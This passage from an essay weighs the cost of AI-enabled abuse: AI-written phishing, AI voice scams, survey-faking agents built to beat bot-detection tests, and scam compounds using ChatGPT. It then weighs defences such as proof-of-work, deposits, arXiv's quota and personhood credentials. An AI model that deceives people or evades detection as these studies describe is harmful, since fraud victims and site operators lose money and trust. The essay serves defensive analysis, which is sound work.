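The AI does better in every row, but the comparison overstates its advantage because the experts actually wrote one email for all 25 or so of their recipients. Half an hour of work then comes to little more than a minute per recipient, about the same as the time assumed for the AI. The AI's advantage therefore depends on targets being too different to receive the same email. The estimates also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so they probably overstate profits, as Heiding and colleagues acknowledge.

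Clicks were much rarer in a later test. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people clicked, which is 11% of the volunteers but only 4.5% of the emails. The emails came from shared templates, which may explain part of the difference from 54%. The volunteers also knew they were in a study of emails and received several within a few days, which could have made them more careful. The test included no human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI did better or worse than a person would have.

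### Phone calls

Phone scams have had higher success rates than email scams, but each call has needed a person to make it. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built an AI caller and tested it on 240 paid participants, who played employees of an invented company. The caller got 52% of them to give away sensitive information. The figure was 77% among participants who had received no warning about such calls and 33% among those who had received the strongest warning.

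Each success cost the caller between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how much warning the participants had. A good warning can therefore more than double the cost per success, though from a very low level. The participants were protecting fictional secrets, and employees might guard real ones more carefully.

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested whether AI agents could complete a scam once the victim was cooperating. The agents had to log in to real accounts, ask for a security code and, in one scam, transfer money out of a bank. A researcher played a victim who believed everything, so the experiment didn't test persuasion. The agents succeeded in 36% of attempts, and each successful scam cost under $0.75 on average.

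That average leaves out the cost of failures. A successful bank transfer cost $2.51, but only one attempt in five worked. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each successful transfer cost about $12.55. This is still trivial next to a typical bank balance, but the cost of failures would matter if few people who answered the phone were as cooperative as the researcher.

### Surveys that pay for human answers

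The profit from deceiving a researcher in a paid survey is easy to calculate because the researcher pays a known amount for each set of answers. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that answers surveys as an invented person and remembers its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. A typical survey cost about five cents to complete, which leaves a profit of about $1.45 if the survey pays $1.50.

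Influencing a poll might not take many of these answers. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 false responses could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American presidential election. At five cents each, 52 responses cost $2.60. The attacker would also need accounts with the company that supplies respondents, and the pollster would have to select those accounts for the survey. Meeting either requirement could cost far more than the answers.

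Better tests can make it unprofitable to fake survey responses with AI. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used tests that look for differences in how people and software complete a survey, such as the rhythm of their typing. The tests caught every agent that outside experts had built without seeing the survey. They never caught an agent whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them, although this agent didn't have to pass reCAPTCHA, one of the five tests. It cost $6.23 to run and the survey paid $1, so it would have lost $5.23 per survey. It would break even if its running cost fell by 84%, unless researchers changed the tests in the meantime.

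In the same study, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five most effective tests varied across seven survey platforms, from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Among people who took the survey in person, it was 2.4%. Some of those who failed may have been real people who looked up answers or pasted in text, so the figures don't measure AI agents alone.

A Prolific-funded study found far less automation. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), it flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were much worse than AI chatbots' answers to the same survey, so the study's lead author thinks they came from old-fashioned scripts. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders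 examine its detection tool. The results of Zhang, Walatka and colleagues support ranking Prolific above Mechanical Turk, though not necessarily the exact rates. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, also argue that Westwood overstates the threat.

One reason AI agents haven't taken over surveys, even if answers cost five cents, may be that the profit depends on having many accounts. *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, an industry article in Research Live, argues that survey fraud pays only at scale and that good platforms prevent that scale by allowing one account per person. An account that completes five surveys a day at a profit of $1.45 each makes about $7 a day, a small return for building a convincing agent.

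Cheap human labour also competes with the software. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how a researcher named Litman invited suspected bots to video interviews and met people in other countries who spoke little or no English. He also found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker IDs for sale.

Genuine participants can use AI too. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants from Prolific tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Anyone pasting from a chatbot didn't need to fake an account or an identity, because the account belonged to a real person.

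### What scammers use AI for

Gressel and colleagues gathered the most direct evidence from real scams by interviewing 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Most were trafficking survivors whom crime syndicates had forced to work in compounds in Southeast Asia. Squire cites an estimate by UN investigators that hundreds of thousands of people have been forced into such work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, mostly by following scripts.

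The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies to paste into the chat. A few compounds were trying out systems that let one worker run several conversations at once, but nobody described an AI that conducted the whole courtship. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than an AI model.

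A courtship is much longer than a furniture sale, so it costs more to automate. Squire's conversations cost 1.5 cents each and mostly ended within three or four turns, so each turn cost roughly half a cent. If a worker has 40 exchanges a day with each of 30 victims, replacing that worker with a model would cost $6 a day at that rate, and probably more, since the model has to process some of the earlier conversation before each reply. A syndicate that pays its workers nothing may well spend less than that on their food and lodging.

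The cheapest models in Squire's test would bring the cost below a dollar, but several of these are Chinese, and insiders said their managers banned Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. The interviews also ended in 2025, so the syndicates may have since changed their minds about the cost.

The interviews can't show what share of fraud involves AI, because the researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and personal contacts, and concentrated on one region. Complaints to the police probably undercount the use of AI, since victims often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote to them. In the week-long experiment, participants reliably identified the AI only after the researchers told them there was one.

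Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that phishing reports grew from around 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so the increase isn't a good measure of AI's effect. Fang and colleagues mention a British engineering company that lost $25 million after an employee joined a video call with a fake chief financial officer. That case shows how large such thefts can be, but not how common they are. On this evidence, AI was a routine tool for human scammers in these compounds by 2025, while scams run entirely by AI are so far known mainly from experiments.

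### Cheaper conversations and total profit

Even if AI handles every conversation, scammers' total profits may rise by less than their costs fall, because victims have limited money and attention. Suppose 1,000 people would answer a marketplace scam, and ten of them would each pay $70 once. At $2.50 per conversation, talking to everyone costs $2,500 and brings in $700, so nobody runs the scam. At 1.5 cents per conversation, talking to everyone costs $15, and the first scammer to use a model makes $685.

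If nine others then contact the same people, the ten scammers still take $700 between them but spend $150, so their total profit falls to $550. Others have a reason to join until about 46 scammers are contacting the same thousand people and almost no profit is left. The victims still lose $700 in total, but everyone else gets 46 times as many messages as they would from one scammer. In practice, people would probably stop answering strangers long before that, which would also hurt honest sellers.

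Skilled staff are also scarce. All 145 insiders said that senior specialists handle the final stage of a romance-baiting scam, when the victim invests. Syndicates don't trust ordinary workers with this stage because a mistake could waste weeks of preparation. If models supplied ten times as many trusting victims, the same specialists would have to pick the most promising ones, so scammers would still select their targets, but only after a model had spent weeks talking to them.

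Finally, the scammer has to get the money out. Suppose the scammer uses a mule account, which receives stolen money and passes it on. If the account costs $200 and the bank closes it after $2,000 has come in (both figures are invented), it adds $7 to the cost of each $70 theft. That is 280 times the 2.5 cents that Squire's models cost per payment. A cheaper model doesn't reduce the cost of the account, and the bank can still stop the payment after the scammer has persuaded the victim. One of the people who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's test, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently fallen for a real scam but kept his money because his bank declined the transaction.

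## Would charging for each attempt stop the abuse?

Spammers pay almost nothing for each extra message, and AI has made conversation nearly as cheap, but a service could charge for each message. The pharmacy spam described earlier earned about $8 per million messages. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per message, or $10 per million, would have made it lose money, while someone who sends 60 emails a day would pay 22 cents a year.

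Instead of charging a fee for each attempt, a service can make senders' computers do some work, ask for a deposit that honest senders get back, or limit how much each person can send.

### Paying with computation

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed requiring senders to compute a "moderately hard" function before a message goes through. This uses the sender's processor time instead of money, so nobody has to collect payments. Adam Back later independently invented a similar scheme called Hashcash.

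Hashcash relies on a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a number that looks random. Changing one character produces a completely different number, and the only practical way to get a particular kind of number is to keep trying texts. The sender's software combines the recipient's address, the time and a counter, then computes the hash. It keeps changing the counter and trying again until the hash, written in binary, begins with the required number of zeros. A requirement of n zeros takes 2ⁿ tries on average, but the recipient's software can check the answer with a single calculation, as *What is proof-of-work?* (2018) explains. Because the text includes the recipient's address, a solution for one recipient is useless for another.

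With 16 zeros, one try in 65,536 succeeds. A computer that makes 50,000 tries a second needs about 1.3 seconds per message, so 60 messages take 79 seconds and a million take 15 days.

### Stolen computers and honest bulk senders

A proof-of-work puzzle has to be hard enough to stop spammers but easy enough for everyone else to solve. Laurie and Clayton looked for a suitable difficulty in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) and concluded that there wasn't one.

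They first considered a spammer who buys computers. Each machine, with its electricity and internet connection, cost about $1 a day, and a spammer with 100 machines might want to earn another $1 a day from each. Spammers were charging advertisers around 0.005 cents per email, so each machine had to send 40,000 emails a day to bring in that $2. But if puzzles made spam scarcer, the price might return to its earlier 0.1 cents, which sellers of fake medicines could still afford. Each machine would then need to send only 2,000 emails a day, and a puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to keep it below that number.

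Most spammers didn't need to buy computers because they could take over other people's. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million infected machines, about as many as a single virus had recently reached. Cutting spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so the puzzle for each message would have to take 346 seconds to solve. The machine's owner would pay for the electricity and might never notice, since the puzzles could run in the background.

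An average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, even after Laurie and Clayton exempted mailing lists. At 346 seconds each, those emails would take almost six hours of computing, and a computer running around the clock could send only about 250 a day. A shop that sent 10,000 order confirmations a day would need 40 computers. In the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 1.56% sent more than the daily limit. Many people also send email in bursts, and an equivalent limit of 11 an hour would have inconvenienced 13% of the customers.

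The calculation for bought computers now looks too pessimistic. At the $8 per million emails that Kanich and colleagues later measured, a machine costing $1 a day has to send 125,000 emails a day to break even, and a 0.7-second puzzle for each email would keep it from sending that many. The calculation for stolen computers doesn't depend on the price of spam, but it assumes that their controllers would keep sending. At 250 emails a day, the pharmacy campaign would have earned a fifth of a cent a day per machine, so the controllers might have used the machines for something else. More profitable spam would survive. Horsfall (2018), in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, quotes Clayton's later view that such charges only "freeze out low profit-margin spam".

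### Charging only some senders

Back objected that the calculations ignored schemes that require proof of work only for the first message between two people, after which friends and colleagues could write to each other without it. Laurie answered in *3. Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) that such schemes might change the result but would add a lot of complications. A shop would still have to do the work to reach each new customer.

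In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen proposed requiring senders to solve a computational puzzle only for email that a spam filter finds suspicious. Suppose a filter flags 95% of spam and 1% of honest email (invented figures). A 346-second puzzle would then take an average of 329 seconds of computing per spam message but only 3.5 seconds per honest one. Someone who sends 60 honest emails a day would need about three and a half minutes of computing, compared with almost six hours if every email required the puzzle.

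The 5% of spam that the filter misses would go through without a puzzle. With about 47 billion spam messages a day in 2004, that would be more than two billion a day, about nine times the volume that Laurie and Clayton were aiming for. Requiring a puzzle can't reduce spam below that level, but it makes a stricter filter easier to tolerate, because an honest sender whose email looks suspicious can solve the puzzle, whereas an ordinary filter might discard the message.

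A service could also charge according to reputation, so that senders with a good record pay little and unknown senders pay a lot. Newcomers would bear most of the cost, much as in Friedman and Resnick's game. Stolen computers are also a problem here, because a thief who took over the computer of someone with an excellent reputation could send at the low rate until complaints arrived. The scheme therefore depends on how quickly a bad message raises the sender's price.

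### Proof of work on today's websites

Many websites now use proof of work against scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to train AI models. One popular tool, Anubis, makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before showing the site. By default the puzzle requires 16 zeros, and a solution is valid for a week.

Ormandy calculated in *Anubis* (August 2025) that a scraper could get a week's access to every website using the project with about six minutes of work on a free cloud computer. The estimate assumes one website for each of the 11,508 people who had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The computer makes roughly two million tries a second, so it solves each puzzle in about a thirtieth of a second. Because the pass lasts a week, the scraper solves the puzzle once per site and can spread that work over every page it copies.

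Scrapers that keep changing their internet address would have to complete Anubis's computation more often. *anubis works*, a forum post defending the tool, points out that troublesome scrapers change addresses to look like many ordinary visitors. It adds that sites can easily slow down a program that keeps one address or openly identifies itself. A website operator who posts as Symbiote described receiving a million requests from over 500,000 addresses, and another commenter replied that each address would need its own pass.

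If so, Ormandy's six minutes become 50,000 hours of computing a week. At an assumed cent per hour, that would cost $500, or about four cents for each of the more than 11,000 websites. Symbiote also thought the requests came from hacked computers. If they did, each computer could solve its own puzzles at its owner's expense, as Laurie and Clayton had warned.

Anubis nevertheless helped many sites. When the open-source project GNOME installed it in March 2025, only about 3.2% of requests got through, according to Slashdot. Brucker (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, also found that it greatly reduced server load. Anubis's developer explains in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that most scrapers couldn't run the script containing the puzzle, so they never attempted it. That advantage lasts only until the scrapers' operators improve their software. According to a statement moelf shared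 in *It seems like the AI crawlers learned how to solve the Anubis challenges*, the code-hosting site Codeberg warned in August 2025 that some apparently had.

*NGCAPTCHA* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that puts a similar puzzle in front of a picture test. The puzzle takes an ordinary browser one or two seconds. Ding and colleagues argue that 100,000 attempts would take an attacker several days of computing, but their settings imply about 6.6 billion tries at the puzzles, which Ormandy's free machine could make in under an hour. Paying people to solve 100,000 picture tests would cost about $100 at $1 per thousand, so the pictures account for almost all of the attacker's cost. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with large botnets could handle the computation.

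A newer proposal, *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025), makes AI agents spend tokens on word puzzles that require lengthy reasoning. Solving a puzzle costs up to 9.2 times as much as creating it. Stolen home computers would be less useful against these puzzles, since few of them can run a large model, but an attacker could still use stolen access to a paid model.

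The 9.2 figure compares the agent's cost with the website's, but an attacker would compare the agent's cost with the value of getting in. The puzzles also suit only services meant to be used by software. In a test on a real website, one agent solved all the puzzles within two to five minutes, while people spent 11 minutes and solved only some.

### Postage and sign-up fees

Unlike a puzzle, a charge in money doesn't favour people with fast computers. But at one cent per email, postage would have cost the world $91 billion a year in 2004, according to Laurie and Clayton's slides. At a thousandth of a cent, the total would have been $91 million, but recording and collecting each payment could easily cost more than the payment itself.

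With postage, spammers who send from infected computers would also be spending the owners' money. To match the volume of spam in 2004, a million infected computers would each have had to send 47,000 emails a day. At one cent per email, each owner would owe $470 a day. A bill that large would at least make the owner look for the virus, while a puzzle running in the background could go unnoticed.

A sign-up fee is easier to collect because it is charged only once per account, or once a year. In October 2023 X began charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year to post, but let them read for free. A dollar is about ten times the average price of a phone verification for X. A spammer earning $8 per million messages would need to send another 125,000 messages from each account to recover the fee. The 25,860 accounts used against Russian protesters in 2011 would have cost an extra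 $25,860, enough to matter to some political attackers but probably not to a government.

X doesn't seem to have published figures on fake accounts before and after the fee, so outsiders can't tell whether the fee worked. Even a fall in fake accounts in those two countries would be hard to interpret, because attackers could have registered elsewhere. The fee also does little to deter fraud that takes $70 or more from each victim.

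### Deposits that honest senders get back

In 2004 Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed an "attention bond", a deposit that a stranger puts up when sending an email. A recipient who finds the message a waste of time can keep the money. Otherwise it goes back to the sender. The sender can usually predict better than any filter whether the recipient will want the message, and the deposit gives the sender a financial reason not to send unwanted ones. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash argued that recipients would sometimes be better off with the bond than with a perfect filter, because a filter can't pay them for their time.

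If the sender puts down a deposit D for each message and recipients keep a share s of the deposits, a message costs the sender sD on average, plus the inconvenience of having the money tied up. This can deter spam even if few recipients keep the deposit. With a one-cent deposit, a million messages put $10,000 at risk. If only one recipient in 1,000 kept the money, the spammer would lose $10, more than the $8 the messages earned.

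Deposits work less well against senders who deceive people successfully. The target of a romance scam enjoys the first message, returns the deposit, and discovers the fraud months later. Deposits also give recipients a reason to keep money they don't deserve, and fraudsters could open mailboxes just to collect deposits from honest senders. Senders can stop writing to someone who keeps deposits unfairly, but they will struggle to avoid someone who keeps opening new mailboxes.

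### arXiv's quota

A quota makes the first few attempts free and forbids the rest, so a rich user can't buy more. arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review, introduced one on 1 October 2026. Each person may submit up to two papers a month and have up to three under consideration at once.

arXiv faced a problem similar to that of free email providers. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that arXiv used to rely on a limit that AI has since removed, which was how fast people could write papers. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Volunteers check the papers. Gault (2026) quotes the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council as saying that a fairly small share of authors submit many of the weak ones. Most of these authors are presumably real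 people, so a test for humans wouldn't stop them.

Submissions rose by another 4% in the first month of the quota, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This doesn't show that the quota failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. Doubling in two years means growth of about 3% a month, but the number also varies from month to month. If 500 people had each been submitting five papers a month, holding them to two would remove 1,500 papers, less than 4% of the total, and ordinary growth could hide that drop.

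The total also doesn't show who submitted the papers, how good they were or how long honest authors had to wait, which were the concerns that led to the quota. The quota applies only to the person who submits a paper, so some authors may have avoided it by taking turns, as telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do. Counting each paper against all of its authors would prevent this, but it would also block a student whose supervisor had already submitted two papers.

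A quota also works only if accounts are reliably linked to people, since someone with ten accounts has ten quotas. arXiv had already made new accounts harder to get in January 2026, when it began requiring an established author to vouch for each one. Previously, an academic email address was enough. In May, arXiv also announced one-year bans for authors who submit careless AI-written work.

The quota limits productive researchers as well as careless ones. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit and that people who use AI well may have more than two good papers a month. Someone with five finished papers now needs three months to submit them, however good they are.

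### Why a flat price is hardest on poor users

If Friedman and Resnick's entry fee were high enough to deter wealthy cheats, it would also shut out honest people with little money. Flat charges for messages or accounts have the same problem. A $1 fee is 12 minutes' pay for someone who earns $5 an hour and one minute's pay for someone who earns $60. To stop an attacker without turning away honest users, a flat price must be higher than an account is worth to the attacker, but no higher than the poorest honest users can spare and are willing to pay for the service.

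That condition is easy to meet for pharmacy spam but much harder for fraud. In the marketplace example above, each conversation brought in 70 cents on average, so a charge would have to exceed that amount to stop the scam. Few honest people selling an old chair would pay 70 cents to answer each enquiry. Chong (2026) points out in *Perceptual Gaps* that some people can't pay online at all.

Proof of work doesn't require a bank card, but it delays people with old devices more. An Anubis puzzle that a free cloud computer solves in a thirtieth of a second can take a phone around two minutes, according to Fudzilla (2025). Making the puzzle harder lengthens both times in proportion, so it doesn't reduce the phone's disadvantage.

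The table compares a flat charge with other arrangements for a person who sends 60 messages a day and a spammer who sends a million. The assumptions are that a filter flags 1% of honest messages and 95% of spam, recipients keep the deposit for the same 1% of honest messages and 90% of spam, and a new account costs ten cents and lasts a day.

| Arrangement | Honest sender's daily cost | Spammer's daily cost |
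|---|---|---|
| One cent for every message | 60 cents | $10,000 |
| One cent for suspicious messages | 0.6 cents | $9,500 |
| One-cent deposit | 0.6 cents | $9,000 |
| Quota of 250 messages per account | Nothing extra | $400 |

Compared with the flat charge, the deposit costs the honest sender a hundredth as much and the spammer almost the same. But the sender needs the money up front. If recipients take a week to decide, 60 messages a day tie up $4.20, which most people can manage. A $20 deposit to open an account could exclude someone with no savings, even if the service always returned it. A deposit is therefore easiest on poor users when it is small, comes back quickly and depends on a judgement that honest people can trust.

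## Can credentials limited to one per person keep fake identities expensive?

Quotas and bans do little if people can open more accounts cheaply, as they can when a phone verification costs 10 cents. A personhood credential would tie accounts to people, and recruiting many people is harder than buying many SIM cards. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an issuer give each person at most one credential, which the holder can use on many sites without anyone being able to connect the visits. The proposal assumes that AI can neither pass as a person offline nor break modern cryptography.

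### From enrolment to a private proof

A person first enrols with an issuer, which could be a government, a charity or a company. The issuer might ask for a document that people must obtain in person, such as a passport, or it might scan part of the body. It could also rely on existing members to vouch for newcomers.

The issuer then checks whether the applicant has enrolled before. With passports, it can keep a list of the numbers already used without recording which credential went to whom. Vouching is a weaker check, because someone with two separate circles of friends may be able to get two credentials.

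An issuer that uses body scans has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so mistakes become more likely as the system grows. If two different people's scans matched once in a billion comparisons (an invented rate), an honest newcomer would have a 1% chance of being turned away as a duplicate with 10 million people enrolled, and a 63% chance with a billion. A stricter definition of a match would turn away fewer honest people but let more cheats enrol twice.

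Adler and colleagues sketch one way to issue the credential. The applicant's phone creates two linked numbers, called a public key and a private key, and the private key never leaves the phone. The issuer keeps a list of valid public keys and lets each person add only one.

To use the credential, the phone sends a site a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the visitor has a private key matching some entry on the list without revealing which entry. The phone also combines the credential with the site's name to produce a number called a nullifier. A person always gets the same nullifier at the same site, so the site can count that person's accounts or keep them out after a ban. The nullifier is different at every other site, and even if the issuer and the sites pool their records, they can't link a person's accounts on different sites.

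Credentials also expire, or holders have to show from time to time that they are still the person who enrolled. Otherwise a thief could use a stolen credential indefinitely.

Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single authority. A site that accepts five issuers would let one person open up to five accounts. That may be few enough to stop someone posing as a crowd, but attackers will go to whichever issuer is easiest to fool.

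### A real person, but perhaps not the one using the account

The proof shows only that an issuer once enrolled a real person, who may not be the one typing or even know about the account. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who verifies one dating profile and lets an AI run a romance scam from it. They argue that the scammer will do worse with one profile than with many. That is probably true, but software can hold hundreds of conversations from a single account, so the site would also need to limit how many strangers each account can contact.

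The scammer could also use other people's credentials. If one credential can verify any number of accounts, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear, where people verify accounts and then hand them over to bots. Even if each credential is limited to one account per site, its holder can sell that account.

The price of using someone else's credential depends on what the holder gives up. Someone who will never use a Norwegian dating site loses nothing if it bans them, so they might verify an account there for little more than a minute's pay. At $5 an hour, that is about 8 cents, as much as the cheapest phone verifications. But the buyer has to find a new person for every account, whereas one worker can solve 300 CAPTCHAs an hour for the same site. Finding each person may well cost more than paying them.

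Some holders can't set the price of their own credentials. A crime syndicate that holds 300 trafficked workers could force each of them to enrol, and would then have 300 genuine credentials.

### The trade in World IDs

The best-known attempt at a global credential is World ID, run by World (formerly Worldcoin), which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. Applicants look into a metal sphere called an Orb. According to the company's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb photographs the eyes and face and turns the images into an iris code, which it uses to check that the person has not already enrolled. The credential then goes to an app on the person's phone.

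In May 2023 a Chinese news outlet reported that sellers were offering iris scans from Cambodia for less than $30. According to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem*, the outlet didn't establish whether the scans were real or whether anyone had registered with them. Worldcoin denied a problem with traded scans but said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud. It said people had been paid to sign up for World IDs that then went to someone else's app (cryptonewz, 2023).

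In such a case the Orb could work perfectly. It scans a real person for the first time, and the iris code matches nobody else's, but no duplicate check can detect that the person is about to give the credential away.

The $30 is weak evidence of what a spammer would have to pay. ForkLog's *Worldcoin to bolster security to tackle the biometric black market* reproduces a social media post saying that buyers in China, where people couldn't register the app, wanted the $20 sign-up reward. Paying $30 for it would make sense only if they expected further payments or a rise in the value of Worldcoin's currency. Still, the price suggests that some people would sell a credential for a few tens of dollars at most. Nobody seems to publish a regular index of these prices like the one for phone verifications.

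Worldcoin changed its sign-up process in response, and it lets people who have lost or sold a World ID reclaim it with a second scan. The company acknowledged that its precautions don't fully solve the problem, according to The Block. But reclaiming makes a purchased ID less valuable, because the seller can take it back. If a credential costs p and a share q of sellers reclaim theirs before the buyer can use them, each usable one costs

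p/(1 − q)

If credentials sell for $30 and half the sellers reclaim theirs, a buyer pays an average of $60 for each one that keeps working. Reclaiming raises the buyer's cost only if the site asks for a new proof later. A buyer who needs the credential for one registration can finish before the seller returns to an Orb to reclaim it.

In 2026, a critic who posts as ZachXBT argued that a black market in verified accounts had weakened World's claim to prove that users are human, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*.

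NASCUS's *Dark Web Identity Trading in Cheap 'Full Identity Packs' Undermine Biometric Security* (2026) reports that criminals can buy a scan of someone's identity card with a matching selfie for about the price of a takeaway meal, and can reuse them to open one account after another. If an issuer accepts photographs of documents, a duplicate check would limit each stolen identity to one credential from that issuer. But if the criminal applied first, the check would also turn away the real owner, who would have to prove that the earlier applicant was an impostor.

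### What limits and bans add to the bill

An attacker who wants to keep 1,000 accounts open on one site for a year will need 12,000 accounts in all if the site closes each one after a month. At $30 per credential, the total cost depends on the site's rules.

| Rule | Credentials needed | Cost for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of accounts per credential | 1 | $30 |
| Three accounts at a time, replaceable after closure | 334 | $10,020 |
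| One account at a time, replaceable after closure | 1,000 | $30,000 |
| One account, and closure bars the credential for good | 12,000 | $360,000 |

Phone verifications at 10 cents each would cost $1,200 for the same 12,000 accounts. The credential is much cheaper for the attacker than the phone check if there is no limit on accounts. A limit and a permanent ban make it 300 times as expensive as the phone check, because the attacker has to pay for another person's credential after every closure.

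At $30 per account, a spammer who earns $8 per million messages would break even only by sending 3.75 million messages from each account before losing it. The marketplace scam that takes $70 from each victim would remain viable. Leaving aside its other costs, it breaks even if three in every seven accounts yield one victim each.

The $360,000 figure applies if the attacker uses each credential on only one site. A broker could rent out the same credential for use on 100 sites, as sellers of phone verifications do with a SIM card. If the broker found customers for all 100, the $30 would work out to 30 cents per site, and the attacker's bill would fall to $3,600, only three times the bill for phone verifications.

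The privacy protections make this hard to stop. A site that bans a credential can't warn other sites, because each site sees a different nullifier, and the issuer can't tell that one credential has opened accounts on 100 sites in an afternoon. Requiring holders to renew in person every month would force the broker to keep paying them, but honest holders would have to renew in person too.

Unlike the supply of SIM cards, the supply of one-per-person credentials is limited by the number of people. With permanent bans, 100 attackers like this one would use up 1.2 million people's access to the site in a year. Attackers would use up the cheapest credentials first, and the rental price would rise. How soon depends on whose credentials the site accepts. Attackers targeting a global site might be able to rent from millions of poor people for whom $30 is a large sum. A Norwegian town consulting its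 residents could accept only credentials issued in Norway, where far fewer people would rent one out for that amount.

Bans also have to outlast the credential. If someone whose credential has expired gets a new one with new nullifiers, every site will treat them as a newcomer. Adler and colleagues similarly note that making lost credentials easy to replace makes theft less worthwhile, but making it too easy can undermine the limit of one per person.

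### Genuine devices and warm bodies

Attestation relies on the scarcity of devices instead of people. The manufacturer builds a secret into each device, which the device uses to sign a statement that its hardware and software are genuine. Apple has used attestation since 2022 in its Private Access Tokens. According to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), a user's device receives a limited batch of one-time tokens and can use them on websites without the visits being linked.

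A genuine phone passes attestation whether it sits in an attacker's rack or someone's pocket, so an attacker's cost per token depends on the price of the phone and how many tokens it receives. Suppose a used phone costs $100, lasts two years and gets 100 tokens a day (all invented figures). It would supply 73,000 tokens at about 0.14 cents each, roughly the price of a solved CAPTCHA. A limit of ten tokens a day would raise the cost to 1.4 cents each, but an honest user might run out before noon.

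*ThermoCAPTCHA* (Paul, Hossen and Hei, 2026) describes a test that takes a single picture with a heat-sensing camera when a visitor submits a form. A small image-recognition model checks the picture for a person. If it finds one, the server issues a token that works only in the same session on the same device, so a worker elsewhere can't pass the test and send the token to a customer.

The model correctly classified 116 of 120 pictures. Printed photographs and a heated mannequin didn't fool it. Paul and colleagues tried to use 1,600 valid tokens on a different device, and the server rejected them all. Visually impaired participants without their glasses passed about 95% of attempts at the test, compared with 48% for reCAPTCHA v2.

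This would disrupt the solving services, but it wouldn't make human presence expensive. Participants took about seven seconds per check, so someone paid $1 an hour to sit at the attacker's machine could complete each check for about 0.2 cents. But the attacker would have to employ people on site instead of buying from a service with thousands of customers.

Few people own a thermal camera, and the cheapest phone attachment that Paul and colleagues mention costs $38. Visitors without one would get an ordinary CAPTCHA, but attackers could choose that option too. The visitor's own software also signs the picture, so the server has to trust that it came from a camera. A camera with attestation could provide better evidence, but visitors would need hardware from an approved manufacturer.

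### Cloudflare's PACT proposal

In June 2026 Cloudflare announced that it was developing Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, with the shopping platform Shopify and the makers of the Chrome, Edge and Firefox browsers. Sites with "strong knowledge of 'personhood'" would issue anonymous tokens, and a visitor's browser would show them to other sites to prove that "a human is in the loop". The announcement doesn't define strong knowledge of personhood, as CBINEWS's *Cloudflare联手主流浏览器，帮网站区分欢迎与不受欢迎的访客* (2026) points out.

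Mozilla, which makes Firefox, describes a more modest system in which a site would learn only whether a visitor is within a limit the site has set. The limit would depend on something scarce the visitor already has, such as a paid subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing. This is weaker than a personhood credential because someone with five subscriptions could get tokens from five companies.

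Any website with suitable knowledge of its users could issue tokens, and Mozilla calls such a site an Anchor. A VPN company, for instance, could vouch for its paying customers, whom many sites now block because they share internet addresses. When a customer visits another site, the browser exchanges one of the Anchor's tokens for a credential that works only with the party enforcing that site's limits, which Mozilla calls the Moderator and which would often be the site itself. The Moderator learns that the token came from one of the Anchors it trusts, but not which one.

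The credential holds a hidden balance. In one such design, whose cryptography Schlesinger explains in *ACT Update* (2026), each request deducts an amount s from the balance b. The browser proves that b is at least s and receives a new credential holding b − s, without revealing b. A Moderator can cut off an abuser by withholding the new credential. Each credential can serve only one request at a time, which makes sharing less useful, according to the IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026). Under PACT, the Moderator could also add to the balance of visitors who behave well.

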